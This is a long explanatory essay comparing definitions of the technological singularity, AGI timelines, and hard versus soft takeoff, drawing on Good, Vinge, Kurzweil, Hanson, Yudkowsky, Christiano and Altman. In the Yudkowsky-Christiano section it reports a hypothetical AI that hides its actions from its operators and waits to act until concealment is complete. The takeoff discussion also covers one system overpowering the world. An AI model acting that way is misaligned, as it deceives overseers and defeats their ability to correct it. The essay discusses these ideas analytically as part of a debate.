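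The doubters point to different weaknesses. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would need far less text and computing power to learn than current models do. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, had been using Astra and found that it worked faster than he did but lacked a creative spark and did nothing he could not do himself. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. He had earlier said that continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning were still unsolved problems.

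Agüera y Arcas's date and Hassabis's are at least five years apart, although both men know the technology well. They disagree partly about what current systems can do, but more about which abilities count. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applied several families of definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition based on performance but failed under three others, which required a certain level and breadth of ability, a full psychological profile, or efficient learning of new skills. It couldn't be judged under an economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise shows that the answer can depend on the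 definition but doesn't settle whether the systems of late 2026 qualify.

In November 2026, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who objected by pointing to physical skills. He said there were still no fully self-driving cars, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and no robots that came close to an untrained eight-year-old.

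LeCun's examples are evidence against the claim that a machine can do everything humans do. They are weaker evidence against AGI as Morris and colleagues define it, because that definition does not require physical abilities. One reader replied that the teenager has had 17 years of training before the first driving lesson. The reply has some merit, but a robot still can't do what the child can.

Strong AI can still be a useful idea if machines gain human abilities at different times. The Industrial Revolution was a real event, even though historians can't name the day it began. If machines surpassed humans in the remaining abilities within two or three years of one another, a vague date would do little harm. If one ability lagged by decades, the problem would be greater, because the strong-AI account would have to either date the singularity too early or delay it until machines gained a skill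 that might not matter.

Good's mechanism applies better to machines with uneven abilities, at least in the version that Chalmers developed for people who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers replaces intelligence with two capacities. The first, such as programming, must amplify itself, meaning that systems that are better at it can build systems that are better still. The second is something people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and it must improve along with the first. Weak memory or poor dexterity would not prevent an explosion unless it held back one of these capacities. The link between the two might fail, in which case machines would become much better at programming but not at science. If the link held, an explosion could be well under way while researchers were still arguing about whether AGI existed.

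## Must the singularity be a sudden break?

An intelligence explosion that began before anyone agreed that AGI existed might have no obvious start. Many writers nevertheless expect the singularity to be a sudden break, while others expect it to be gradual. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because people who expect a "discontinuity" may have any of three things in mind:

- **A jump:** some measure of progress suddenly lands far above its earlier trend.
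- **An unmanageable pace:** change comes so fast that governments, courts and companies cannot respond in time.
- **A change in kind:** the leading minds are no longer human.

### Smooth growth and sudden effects

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. In one record of chess programs, the jump in 2007 was worth a bit over five years. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in technology. The researchers had verified around five, excluding trivial cases in which a quantity rises from zero because someone has made the first example of something, as the number of strong AIs will if anyone builds one.

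In 2007, computer chess made five years' progress at once, but this made little difference to anyone outside the field because the best programs were already stronger than any person. The change in kind had come ten years earlier, with Deep Blue's victory in 1997.

A simple model shows how a smooth trend can produce the other two kinds of break. Suppose people do 100 units of intellectual work every year, while machines do 1 unit in year 0 and double their output each year after that.

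| Year | Work done by machines | Total work | Machines' share | Growth in total over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | 1% | |
| 3 | 8 | 108 | 7% | 4% |
| 5 | 32 | 132 | 24% | 14% |
| 7 | 128 | 228 | 56% | 39% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,124 | 91% | 84% |

The machines' output follows its trend throughout, so there is no jump. But during year 7, machines begin to do most of the intellectual work. If a parliament began drafting a law in year 5, it would be writing for a world in which people did three-quarters of that work. By the time the law passed in year 10 and took effect, people would be doing less than a tenth.

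Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the timescale. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that the growth of the world economy over the last 10,000 years fits a single hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. On a graph covering millennia, the industrial revolution still looks sudden. The essay calls such growth "continuous, but fast". AI Impacts notes that an intelligence explosion could look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it, though it would not strictly be one, since each step would be only a little faster than the last.

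### Kurzweil's accelerating change

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) gives the best-known account of a singularity without a sudden break. It defines the singularity as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so ...", and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil writes that mathematically there will be "no discontinuity, no rupture", because growth rates will remain finite. He expects growth to become so steep before the middle of the century that it will look vertical, but only to people who have not enhanced their minds.

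Kurzweil bases this forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In his view, each stage of evolution builds on the results of the last and so takes less time, and technology continues the process that biology began. He gives computers as an example. Engineers designed the first ones with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire. Later engineers chose only the high-level parameters of a new computer, and existing computers worked out twelve intermediate levels of design.

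Kurzweil means the law to apply to technology in general, and he estimates that the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade. The power of information technology doubles about every year, and this doubling time is getting shorter because cheaper computers attract more money for developing the next ones. He concludes that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This figure can be reproduced by applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade, which gives 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800.

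In Good's argument, self-improving machines would start something new. Kurzweil also expects machines to redesign themselves in ever faster cycles, but he uses this to explain how an old trend can continue once the pace has become too fast for human engineers.

He therefore gives strong AI and the singularity separate dates. In the 2005 book, he expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that judges could not tell their conversation from a person's. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on a University of Southern California website, reports that he expects AI to do everything a human can by 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045, when people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both dates and the merger with machines.

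The gap between 2029 and 2045 exists because a machine that matches one human mind adds little to total intelligence. Kurzweil assumes that biological intelligence stays roughly fixed while machine intelligence keeps doubling, as in the table above, so the machine part eventually dominates. A billionfold increase takes about thirty doublings, or one every six or seven months over those sixteen years. Yearly doubling would therefore be too slow unless the doubling time shortened or the number of machines increased greatly.

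Kurzweil's historical evidence is weaker than his charts make it appear. He plots important events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, by how long ago each happened and how long it took for the next one to occur. On logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line. He argues that the pattern does not depend on his choice of events, because fifteen lists by different authors give the same result.

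But all the authors lived recently, and people tend to divide the recent past more finely than the distant past. The method of plotting also helps produce the line. The gap between two past events can't be longer than the time since the earlier one, so the gaps have to shrink towards the present.

The line is also inconsistent with the exponential growth that Kurzweil describes. He gives two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web. Each gap is roughly half the time from the earlier event to the writing of his book. If every gap were half the remaining time, infinitely many important events would have taken place by the day he drew the chart, which would be a finite-time singularity in about 2005.

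Kurzweil's evidence about particular technologies is better. In 1990 some biochemists thought it would take a century or more to read the human genome, since they had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. If output doubles every year from that level, the work takes under fourteen years, and the Human Genome Project did finish in 2003. The same reasoning has also failed. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that in fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil told him they would be available in five to ten years. No such drug had appeared by 2013.

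### Does the curve have a special point?

The main objection to defining the singularity by a curve is that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere. Kurzweil writes of the "knee of the curve", where slow growth seems to turn explosive, but its position depends on how one draws the graph. If a quantity doubles every year, a graph of the first ten years seems to bend upwards in about year 7. If the graph is extended to twenty years, the first ten look flat and the bend appears in about year 17. Kurzweil tells a story about a lake owner who goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1% of his lake and comes back to find they have covered all of it and killed his fish. The pads doubled at the same rate throughout, and the last few doublings were special because of the size of the lake.

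Kurzweil can partly answer this, since he thinks the growth rate itself is rising. If so, the pace of change will eventually pass any given level, but someone still has to choose the level. If the pace doubles every decade, it will be ten times that of the year 2000 in about 2033, a hundred times in about 2066, and a thousand times in about 2100. In 2045 it will be about 23 times as fast, and nothing in the curve singles out that number. Kurzweil needs the comparison with human intelligence to get his date, so his definition by pace relies on a change in kind.

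Another objection is that exponential growth usually stops. Many technologies follow an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. Early on, an S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year forever, while another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they are at 32 and 31, after ten at 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and 970.

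Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off, but argues that a new one then takes over, so that a series of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. He counted the integrated circuits behind Moore's law as the fifth such technology in computing and expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to be the sixth. The earlier successions show that the trend can outlast a single technology, but not that a successor will always be ready in time, and so few cases are weak evidence for a law.

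The growth has to slow eventually, even on Kurzweil's account. He expects intelligence to use nearby matter and energy for computing as efficiently as physics allows, and then to spread through the universe as fast as information can travel. If that limit is the speed of light, the region within reach grows only with the cube of time. It grows eightfold between years 10 and 20, but only by about 3% between years 1,000 and 1,010. Kurzweil hopes there may be ways around the light-speed limit, though he calls the idea highly speculative.

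An older definition, which circulated among the Extropians, places the singularity at the inflection point of an S-curve, when change is fastest, just before it starts to slow. An exponential curve has no such point. In the example with a ceiling of 1,000, the inflection point comes shortly before the end of year 10, when the quantity reaches 500.

This definition requires no break, and it makes the singularity the beginning of a slowdown. By then, percentage growth has fallen to half its original rate. The date is also hard to recognise at the time, because finding the halfway point requires knowing the ceiling, and a temporary dip in progress would look much the same.

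### Hard and soft takeoff

Kurzweil's trend covers the whole economy and leaves open whether one group could race ahead of everyone else. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this possibility in 2008 and published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. Yudkowsky defended a hard takeoff, in which a single system improves itself until it can overpower the rest of the world. Hanson expected growth to speed up a great deal, but across a large part of the economy at once.

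Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. The company keeps the improvements to itself and uses them to make more, planning to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools for building better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen the value of computers and much of what people would do with them, yet his team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson explained the team's limited productivity by arguing that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which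 usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough, because they helped the team without changing its members' brains. Similarly, natural selection had produced better animals for billions of years while selection itself hardly changed. Because an AI that rewrote its own code would not have this limit, he rejected forecasts that extrapolate from past growth, including Kurzweil's use of Moore's law.

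Hanson answered that being able to change one's own design does not mean knowing how to improve it. He also argued that if changes to the process of improvement itself mattered most, as Yudkowsky held, the largest historical accelerations should coincide with inventions such as writing and science. But farming probably led to writing, and Hanson thought that industry owed more to networks of specialists than to a scientific way of thinking. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was measuring population and production, which are distant effects of better ideas. The objection has some force, but it makes Yudkowsky's theory harder to test.

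They disagreed most sharply about whether improvements would spread. Hanson listed conditions that keep competitors close together, including leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on one another's products. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier transitions, mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

Yudkowsky replied that AI programs of the time differed so much from one another that they could hardly exchange anything they had learned. A system could modify its own code much more easily than it could sell the modification to a differently built system. Biological humans would gain the least, because nobody could install the improvements in a brain. He compared humans to a country that could not adopt any new technology.

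The argument about humans still stands, but the one about AI programs has become weaker. Most leading systems now share a basic design, the transformer, and some companies release trained models for others to adapt. But laboratories still keep many methods secret, so a leader could gain a lasting advantage. Hanson's picture is also dated. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, and machine learning has progressed much faster than uploading.

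The terms "hard" and "soft" takeoff combine several of these issues. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, treats a takeoff's speed, its continuity and the concentration of power among AI systems separately. A takeoff could be continuous and still finish within a month, or it could involve a large jump in ability that spread to every company within a week.

### An explosion with a slow takeoff

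In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an intelligence explosion is compatible with gradual change. He accepted that people would use powerful AI to develop better AI and that this would lead to runaway growth. But he expected AI that speeds up research a little to come first, then AI that speeds it up a lot, and only then AI that speeds it up enormously. He saw AI as another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth of the past.

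Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, which is far outside recent experience. The first one-year doubling could follow immediately, so even in a "slow" takeoff, output could double over four years and then double again in the fifth. Institutions might easily fail to keep up with such growth, even though it involves no sudden jump.

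Christiano's main argument is that somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before the full version. A slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would already transform the world, and growth would be almost as fast as with the full version. He therefore thinks a slow takeoff means AI will have a large effect sooner, in the years before superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later discussed the post in an online exchange. Yudkowsky agreed that there would be precursors but denied that their effects would be nearly as large. He noted that Fermi's pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical, and that the Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but those prototypes did not fly 80% as well. His most worrying example was an AI that wants to hide its actions from its operators. If it can hide only 95% of what its actions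 mean, it has a reason to do nothing and wait. If it can hide everything, it has a reason to act, so a small, smooth gain in ability would produce a sudden change in behaviour.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the economy would give much warning. A company might design a vaccine in a day and then spend months getting permission to sell it, so better AI would add little to output until it could get around the bureaucracy. He thought the economy would most likely grow by about 5% a year, and then everyone would die within seconds.

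Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution did not select animals for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to build useful machines and should make steadier progress. Yudkowsky thought this explained too little. He argued that if a fairly small genetic change made one species competent in so many new fields, then there are designs in which a small change has that effect, and AI developers might come across one.

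Yudkowsky's examples show that smooth progress in technology can have abrupt effects, but not how often it does. AI Impacts' finding that large jumps are rare gives some support to Christiano. Both men expect AI to improve AI, so evidence of recursive self-improvement cannot settle their dispute.

### Altman's gentle singularity

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was already past the event horizon. He also wrote that people were not yet talking to AI all day, that robots were not walking the streets, and that the situation was much less weird than it seemed it should be. He expected people to find wonders routine and later to accept nothing less.

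Altman and Kurzweil are closer than Fortune (2026) suggests. It contrasts Altman's gradual transformation with Kurzweil's version, which it describes as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict progress. Altman writes that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve", which is nearly Kurzweil's own position. Both also expect people to merge with machines. Kurzweil finds it difficult, "although not impossible", to look beyond the singularity, so he does not think the future after it is wholly unpredictable.

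If Altman's smooth curve has no special point, its shape doesn't support his claim that humanity has passed the event horizon. He can't mean the event horizon as a limit on prediction either, because he goes on to predict systems that can work out novel insights in 2026, perhaps robots that can do real-world tasks in 2027, and people in the 2030s who still love their families and swim in lakes. He may mean that there is no way back. His closest argument for this is that the hardest scientific insights have already been made and will take AI very far. That gives a reason to expect progress to continue but doesn't show that nobody could stop it.

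Altman's evidence for self-improvement is more specific. Scientists had told OpenAI that AI made them two or three times as productive, and researchers were using it to build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and acknowledged that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without human help.

This falls short of Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines do the designing. Even if the reported gains applied to all of AI research, a threefold increase in productivity would fit ten years of work into a little over three, which is a single speed-up rather than a self-sustaining series. Altman raises the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year or a month. If that happened and machines were doing the designing, a smooth curve would not rule out an intelligence explosion, because Good uses "explosive" to mean only far faster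 than ever before.

Vinge's definition was not met either. Altman wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence, so by his own account it did not yet exist. He claimed that ChatGPT was in some sense more powerful than any human who had ever lived, but his reason was that hundreds of millions of people relied on it, which does not make it superhumanly intelligent. Vinge counted a gradual arrival, or soft takeoff, as a singularity, though he expected the result to be strikingly evident.

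A smooth change would not necessarily be gentle. Altman relies on people's ability to adapt to almost anything, and gives the change in jobs after the industrial revolution as a recent example. But workers and governments had generations to make that adjustment. If AI research ever did advance by a decade every month, it would advance by 240 years in the two years a government might take to pass a law, and the law would respond to an outdated situation.

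## What does each definition include and leave out?

Two people can agree with Altman that progress follows one smooth curve and still disagree about whether it includes a singularity, because they define the word differently. Yudkowsky tried to sort the meanings in a short 2007 essay and found three schools of thought. In 2010, Sandberg listed nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity*.

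### Three schools

Yudkowsky gives each school a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so people who expect as much change as they have seen in their own lives expect too little. | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive. |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than humans will create a future that differs in kind from the present. | Nobody can predict that future at all. |
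| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds will be better at making minds smarter still. | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it. |

The three schools' core claims support one another. If technological progress speeds up further progress, minds smarter than ours may arrive sooner than people intuitively expect. Those minds could then improve themselves, and a world they ran would probably be very different from ours. Yudkowsky wrote that the schools' strong claims tend to contradict one another, and he was annoyed by people who blended all three schools into "Singularity paste".

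His example of a contradiction is a forecast that extends Moore's law from 2007 to 2099. A doubling every two years would give 46 doublings and make computers about 70 trillion times as powerful. If smarter-than-human AI arrives in 2047, after 20 of these doublings, the forecast assumes that the other 26 will still take two years each, as the first 20 did when people designed the chips.

Anyone who accepts the strong explosion claim has to reject that assumption, because research would run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. If machine researchers worked ten times as fast as human ones, and nothing else held them up, the 26 doublings would take a little over five years, and computers would reach the level forecast for 2099 in 2052. If the machines worked a million times as fast, which Yudkowsky thinks physics allows, the doublings would take 27 minutes.

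The strong event-horizon claim undermines the forecast in another way. After 2047, superhuman minds would decide what to build, and they might want far more chips than the trend predicts, or none. If we cannot predict their choices, we cannot say how much computing power there will be in 2099. The same reasoning counts against the strong explosion claim, because saying that the ascent will go all the way to superintelligence means predicting what minds smarter than ours will do.

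A defender of the extrapolation could answer that machines already help to design machines. Tyler, in *Against The Singularity*, notes that designing a chip takes an enormous amount of computing, so Moore's law may already reflect some of the feedback. But for the doubling time to stay at two years until 2099, the work would have to keep getting harder by just enough to offset the workers' increasing speed for half a century.

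Yudkowsky also thought that most other definitions of the singularity lacked separate premises and conclusions. He criticised the old Extropian definition, which places the singularity at the moment when technology develops fastest. He asked what makes this moment interesting, apart from the definition, and what follows from it. One could ask the same about the moment when strong AI first exists. Yudkowsky does not list a strong-AI school, and by his test the strong-AI definition would not count as one without an added argument, like Chalmers's, that much more intelligent machines would soon follow.

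The test is reasonable for a school of thought but too demanding for a definition. Astronomers can define an eclipse without arguing that eclipses matter or that one is due. A definition that leaves out such claims also has an advantage, because people who disagree about whether a singularity is coming can still agree on what the term means.

### Nine meanings

Sandberg's list is longer because he also includes writers on economics, cities and the growth of complex systems. The last column of the table shows whether each meaning, as he words it, involves intelligence.

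| Meaning | What happens | Proponents he names | About intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. | Kurzweil, Smart | No |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology. | Flake | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop. | Good, Yudkowsky | Yes |
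| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates minds smarter than human ones. | The Singularity Institute | Yes |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict. | Vinge | Partly |
| Phase transition | Society shifts to a new form of organisation, for example when AI succeeds humanity. | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen | Partly |
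| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, until a crisis changes the system. | Sornette, West | No |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down. | The Extropian FAQ, Modis | No |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinite by a definite date. | Few, if any | No |

Only two of Sandberg's nine meanings always involve a rise in intelligence. None refers to the arrival of strong AI, which suggests that few of the writers he surveyed treated human-level machines as the singularity itself. He puts Vinge under the prediction horizon, although Vinge's usual definition is closer to the emergence of superintelligence. Sandberg acknowledges that Vinge's 1993 essay uses several meanings.

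Anders Sandberg thinks the nine meanings of "singularity" he lists fall into three main groups, which nearly match Yudkowsky's schools. Within any group, a singularity can be local, with a few people advancing far ahead of everyone else, or global, with the whole economy changing together. Its timescale can be that of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. Two people who both expect an intelligence explosion may therefore have very different events in mind.

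Some of the models Sandberg reviews show how much the meanings can differ. In what he calls a linear takeover, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Suppose people score between 90 and 110 on some scale, and the best machine starts at 10 and gains 2 points a year. It spends forty years below the human range and ten years within it, then exceeds it. Superintelligence emerges without progress ever accelerating, though it seems sudden to people who pay little attention to differences below the human level.

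Another model yields accelerating change without superintelligence. Hanson found that he could fit estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of exponential growth, which correspond to hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the first, every 909 in the second and every 6.3 in the third. Bostrom calculates in *Superintelligence* (2014) that another jump of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks. On a loose reading of the accelerating-change account, the arrivals of farming and industry were singularities too, even though no mind in either period was more than human. Hanson has written that the industrial revolution deserves to be called one.

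### Six test cases

If ultraintelligent machines suddenly began to design better ones, and nobody could foresee the results, nearly everyone would call it a singularity. The definitions give different answers about futures in which some part of that story is missing. Here are six:

- **Stalled AI.** A machine matches humans at every intellectual task, but nobody can make it more intelligent or faster.
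- **Runaway humans.** People enhance their brains or upload their minds, and each generation designs better enhancements for the next. Nobody builds a separate AI.
- **Narrow explosion.** AI systems take over AI research and become explosively better at it, but remain weak at everything else.
- **Slow ascent.** Machines take forty years to rise from the human level to superintelligence, and the economy stays fairly predictable throughout.
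- **Nanotechnology.** Machines that assemble goods atom by atom make them almost free, without any superhuman minds.
- **War.** A nuclear war makes all long-range forecasts worthless.

In the table, "yes" means the case counts as a singularity even on a strict reading of the account, and "loosely" means it counts only on a looser reading.

| Case | Good's account | Vinge's superhumanity test | Event-horizon account | Strong-AI account | Accelerating-change account |
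|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled AI | No | No | Loosely | Yes | Loosely |
| Runaway humans | Loosely | Yes | Yes | Loosely | Yes |
| Narrow explosion | Loosely | No | No | No | Loosely |
| Slow ascent | Loosely | Yes | No | Yes | Loosely |
| Nanotechnology | No | No | Loosely | No | Loosely |
| War | No | No | Loosely | No | No |

On the loose reading, Good's account covers any minds that design their successors, however narrow or slow. The event-horizon account covers any failure of long-range forecasting, whether or not superhuman minds cause it. The strong-AI account covers uploaded humans, and the accelerating-change account covers any period of extremely fast technological change, even if human intelligence stays the same. A reading of the event-horizon account that required absolute unpredictability would probably exclude all six cases.

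**Stalled AI** is a clear singularity only on the strong-AI account, and even Wood's fuller definition on Transpolitica excludes it.

The two "loosely" verdicts depend on what the machines cost. Sandberg describes a model by Hanson in which machines become cheap enough to replace human workers. The economy then grows at least ten times as fast as today and doubles in months, partly because factories can build new workers on demand instead of waiting for people to grow up. The model doesn't require machines to be smarter than people. Such an economy would fit the loose accelerating-change account and invalidate most long-range forecasts. If the machines were as uneconomical as Good expected, neither would happen, and the singularity would be limited to one expensive computer.

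**Runaway humans** easily fit Vinge's definition, since in 1993 he listed computers as only one of several means of creating greater-than-human intelligence. Good's three sentences are about machines, but people can also use their intelligence to create greater intelligence, which can then do the same. Yudkowsky gives the example of people with brain-computer interfaces, who would probably use their extra intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. The description on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, also includes augmented or genetically altered humans as a route to an intelligence explosion. Good had considered specially bred people as a fallback in 1962.

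Whether human enhancement involves strong AI depends on the kind of enhancement. A person with a better brain is not an artificial intelligence. An upload is harder to classify, because it runs on a computer and does whatever a human mind does, but nobody designed the mind. Human enhancement also fits the accelerating-change account, since Kurzweil's singularity involves people merging with machines, although he expects human-level AI to exist first.

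The **narrow explosion** resembles a model by Solomonoff that Sandberg works through. The model starts when machines reach near-human ability at research, and it treats human and machine researchers as a single community. Money spent on AI adds machine researchers. As the community grows, computing gets cheaper faster, so the same money buys more machine researchers. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys initially doubles every four years. If a year's spending at first buys machines equal to the whole human community, the community in the model becomes infinite in under five years. If it buys only a hundredth of that, this takes a little over 21 years.

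This case includes Good's mechanism but not his ultraintelligent machine, which must surpass people at everything. The systems would also fail Vinge's test and the strong-AI account, and change would be fast in only one field. Sandberg stresses that the model describes a particular technological community rather than technology in general, but he thinks it plausible that such rapid growth in computing power would change society profoundly. The case is therefore more useful for testing definitions than for forecasting. If skill at AI research soon led to skill at other things, the case would meet the other definitions too.

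The **slow ascent** counts as a singularity for Vinge, who wrote in 1998 that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. In a message to the mailing list, he included a scenario he called Metaman, in which humanity and its technology gradually grow into a single superhuman organism. He recalled that when the subject came up at a conference in 1982, someone in the audience said that this had already happened centuries ago. This is a problem for the superhumanity test, because the singularity may have no recognisable date if the test sets no minimum speed and counts organisations as minds.

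Good's three-sentence argument from 1965 sets no minimum speed, so the slow ascent fits it as long as the machines do the designing. A strict reading would also apply his 1962 note, in which he took "explosive" to mean far faster than ever before in any science. A fairly predictable forty-year rise would probably not meet that standard. Under the accelerating-change account, the answer depends on the growth rate, which can't be inferred from the economy being predictable. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes about 3.3 times as large in forty years, while one that doubles every four years becomes 1,024 times as large and is just as easy to extrapolate.

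In 1998 Vinge agreed with Bostrom that **nanotechnology** would not lead to a singularity without superintelligence, because tools and design problems would become so complex that progress would level off. This prediction may be wrong, but Vinge's definition excludes nanotechnology without superintelligence even if progress continues. Kurzweil's written definition requires only very rapid change that transforms life irreversibly, which nanotechnology might bring by making goods nearly free. But his date of 2045 depends on a billionfold increase in intelligence, and someone who treats this increase as part of the definition would have to exclude nanotechnology alone.

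A **war** counts as a singularity only if the event is defined purely by the failure of forecasts. Sandberg's wording of the prediction horizon avoids this result by limiting the causes to rapid change and superhuman intelligence. When the novelist David Brin offered Vinge a choice between a singularity, self-destruction and a retreat to traditional society, Vinge placed his own idea under the first and called self-destruction a separate and quite plausible scenario. He added that a singularity might destroy humanity as a side effect, so a war started by superhuman machines would be consistent with his definition.

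### Causes and effects

On the loose readings, Good's account and the event-horizon account differ on five of the six cases and agree only on runaway humans. Vinge's test differs from the event-horizon account on four cases, from Good's account only on the narrow explosion, and from the strong-AI account only on stalled AI.

Under strict readings, the event-horizon and accelerating-change accounts instead agree on every case, while the strong-AI account differs from both on three. Other cases would give different numbers, but the definition based on unpredictability would probably still differ from the others, because many different things can make forecasts fail.

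Superhuman intelligence and unpredictability can each occur without the other. Forecasts remain fairly good in the slow ascent, even though superhuman minds arrive, and they fail in the war, where no such minds exist. Vinge usually treated unpredictability as an effect of superhuman intelligence. That link is an empirical claim, and the choice of definition affects whether anyone can test it. If the singularity is the arrival of superhuman minds, then "the future after the singularity will be unpredictable" may be false, and Hanson's objections are evidence against it. The same sentence is true by definition if the singularity is the point where prediction fails, so it gives no information about machines.

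In the 1998 discussion, Hanson complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhumans would come and how fast change would then be, but left them out of his concept and would not defend them. Hanson had set up the discussion to examine these opinions, so it was fair to complain that Vinge would not defend them. But leaving them out of the concept was sensible, because Vinge could then be wrong about the speed and still be right about whether there had been a singularity.

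It is harder to say whether speed or superhuman intelligence comes first. Kurzweil expects accelerating technology to produce superhuman intelligence, whereas Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to accelerate technology, and both could be right at different stages. Bostrom suggests that people persuaded by charts of economic growth may struggle to imagine an economy that doubles within weeks without minds much faster and more efficient than biological ones, though his own case for taking machine superintelligence seriously does not rely on such charts. If those people are right, growth at that pace would be strong evidence of superhuman minds. Slow growth would be weaker evidence of their absence, as the linear takeover shows.

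In Good's account, superhuman intelligence both causes the explosion and results from it, because the first ultraintelligent machine sets off a process that produces machines far beyond it. Chalmers thought the process could also start with a system below the human level. Superhuman minds would then be only a result of the explosion, and an observer waiting for the first one would notice the explosion late.

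### Should the word be dropped?

Some writers conclude that the word "singularity" does more harm than good. Bostrom writes that people have used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it has acquired an almost millenarian aura. Since most of its meanings are irrelevant to his argument, he uses "intelligence explosion" and "machine superintelligence" instead. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) began their survey by listing what they were not claiming, including that Moore's law would continue, that technological trends would be exponential and that faster computers would mean faster thought. They thought this was necessary because the public associates the word with such claims. AISafety.info, an introductory site about AI risk, reports that AI alignment researchers no longer use the word much.

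Tyler makes the fullest case for abandoning the word "singularity". He argues that exponential growth isn't singular, because mice that find a pile of grain also multiply exponentially. A prediction horizon recedes as people approach it, so it doesn't correspond to any event. If "singular" means unique, then the moon landings and the Second World War were also singularities. Tyler considers the intelligence explosion a reasonable idea, but thinks it already has a good name. Historians call radical changes such as those in farming and industry revolutions, and he expects them to speak one day of an intelligence revolution. He suspects that people prefer "singularity" because they have something to sell.

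He is right that the word fits exponential growth badly, and his point about mice is hard to answer. He expects better data and bigger computers to keep improving our forecasts, so that no breakdown ever comes, but this assumes that forecasting will improve at least as fast as the world becomes harder to predict. A commercial motive for using the word also doesn't show that it has no meaning.

Replacing the term "singularity" would not end the confusion either. Tyler says that the intelligence explosion is already happening, because computers write most of the world's machine code and companies are intelligent systems that improve themselves. This stretches Good's term "intelligence explosion" to cover events that involve no ultraintelligent machine. AISafety.info lists "hard takeoff", "fast takeoff", "discontinuous takeoff" and "FOOM" among the newer expressions, but warns that these too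 have been used with overlapping and sometimes changing meanings. "Revolution" is even vaguer, since it does not specify whether machines design machines, whether they surpass people or how long the change takes.

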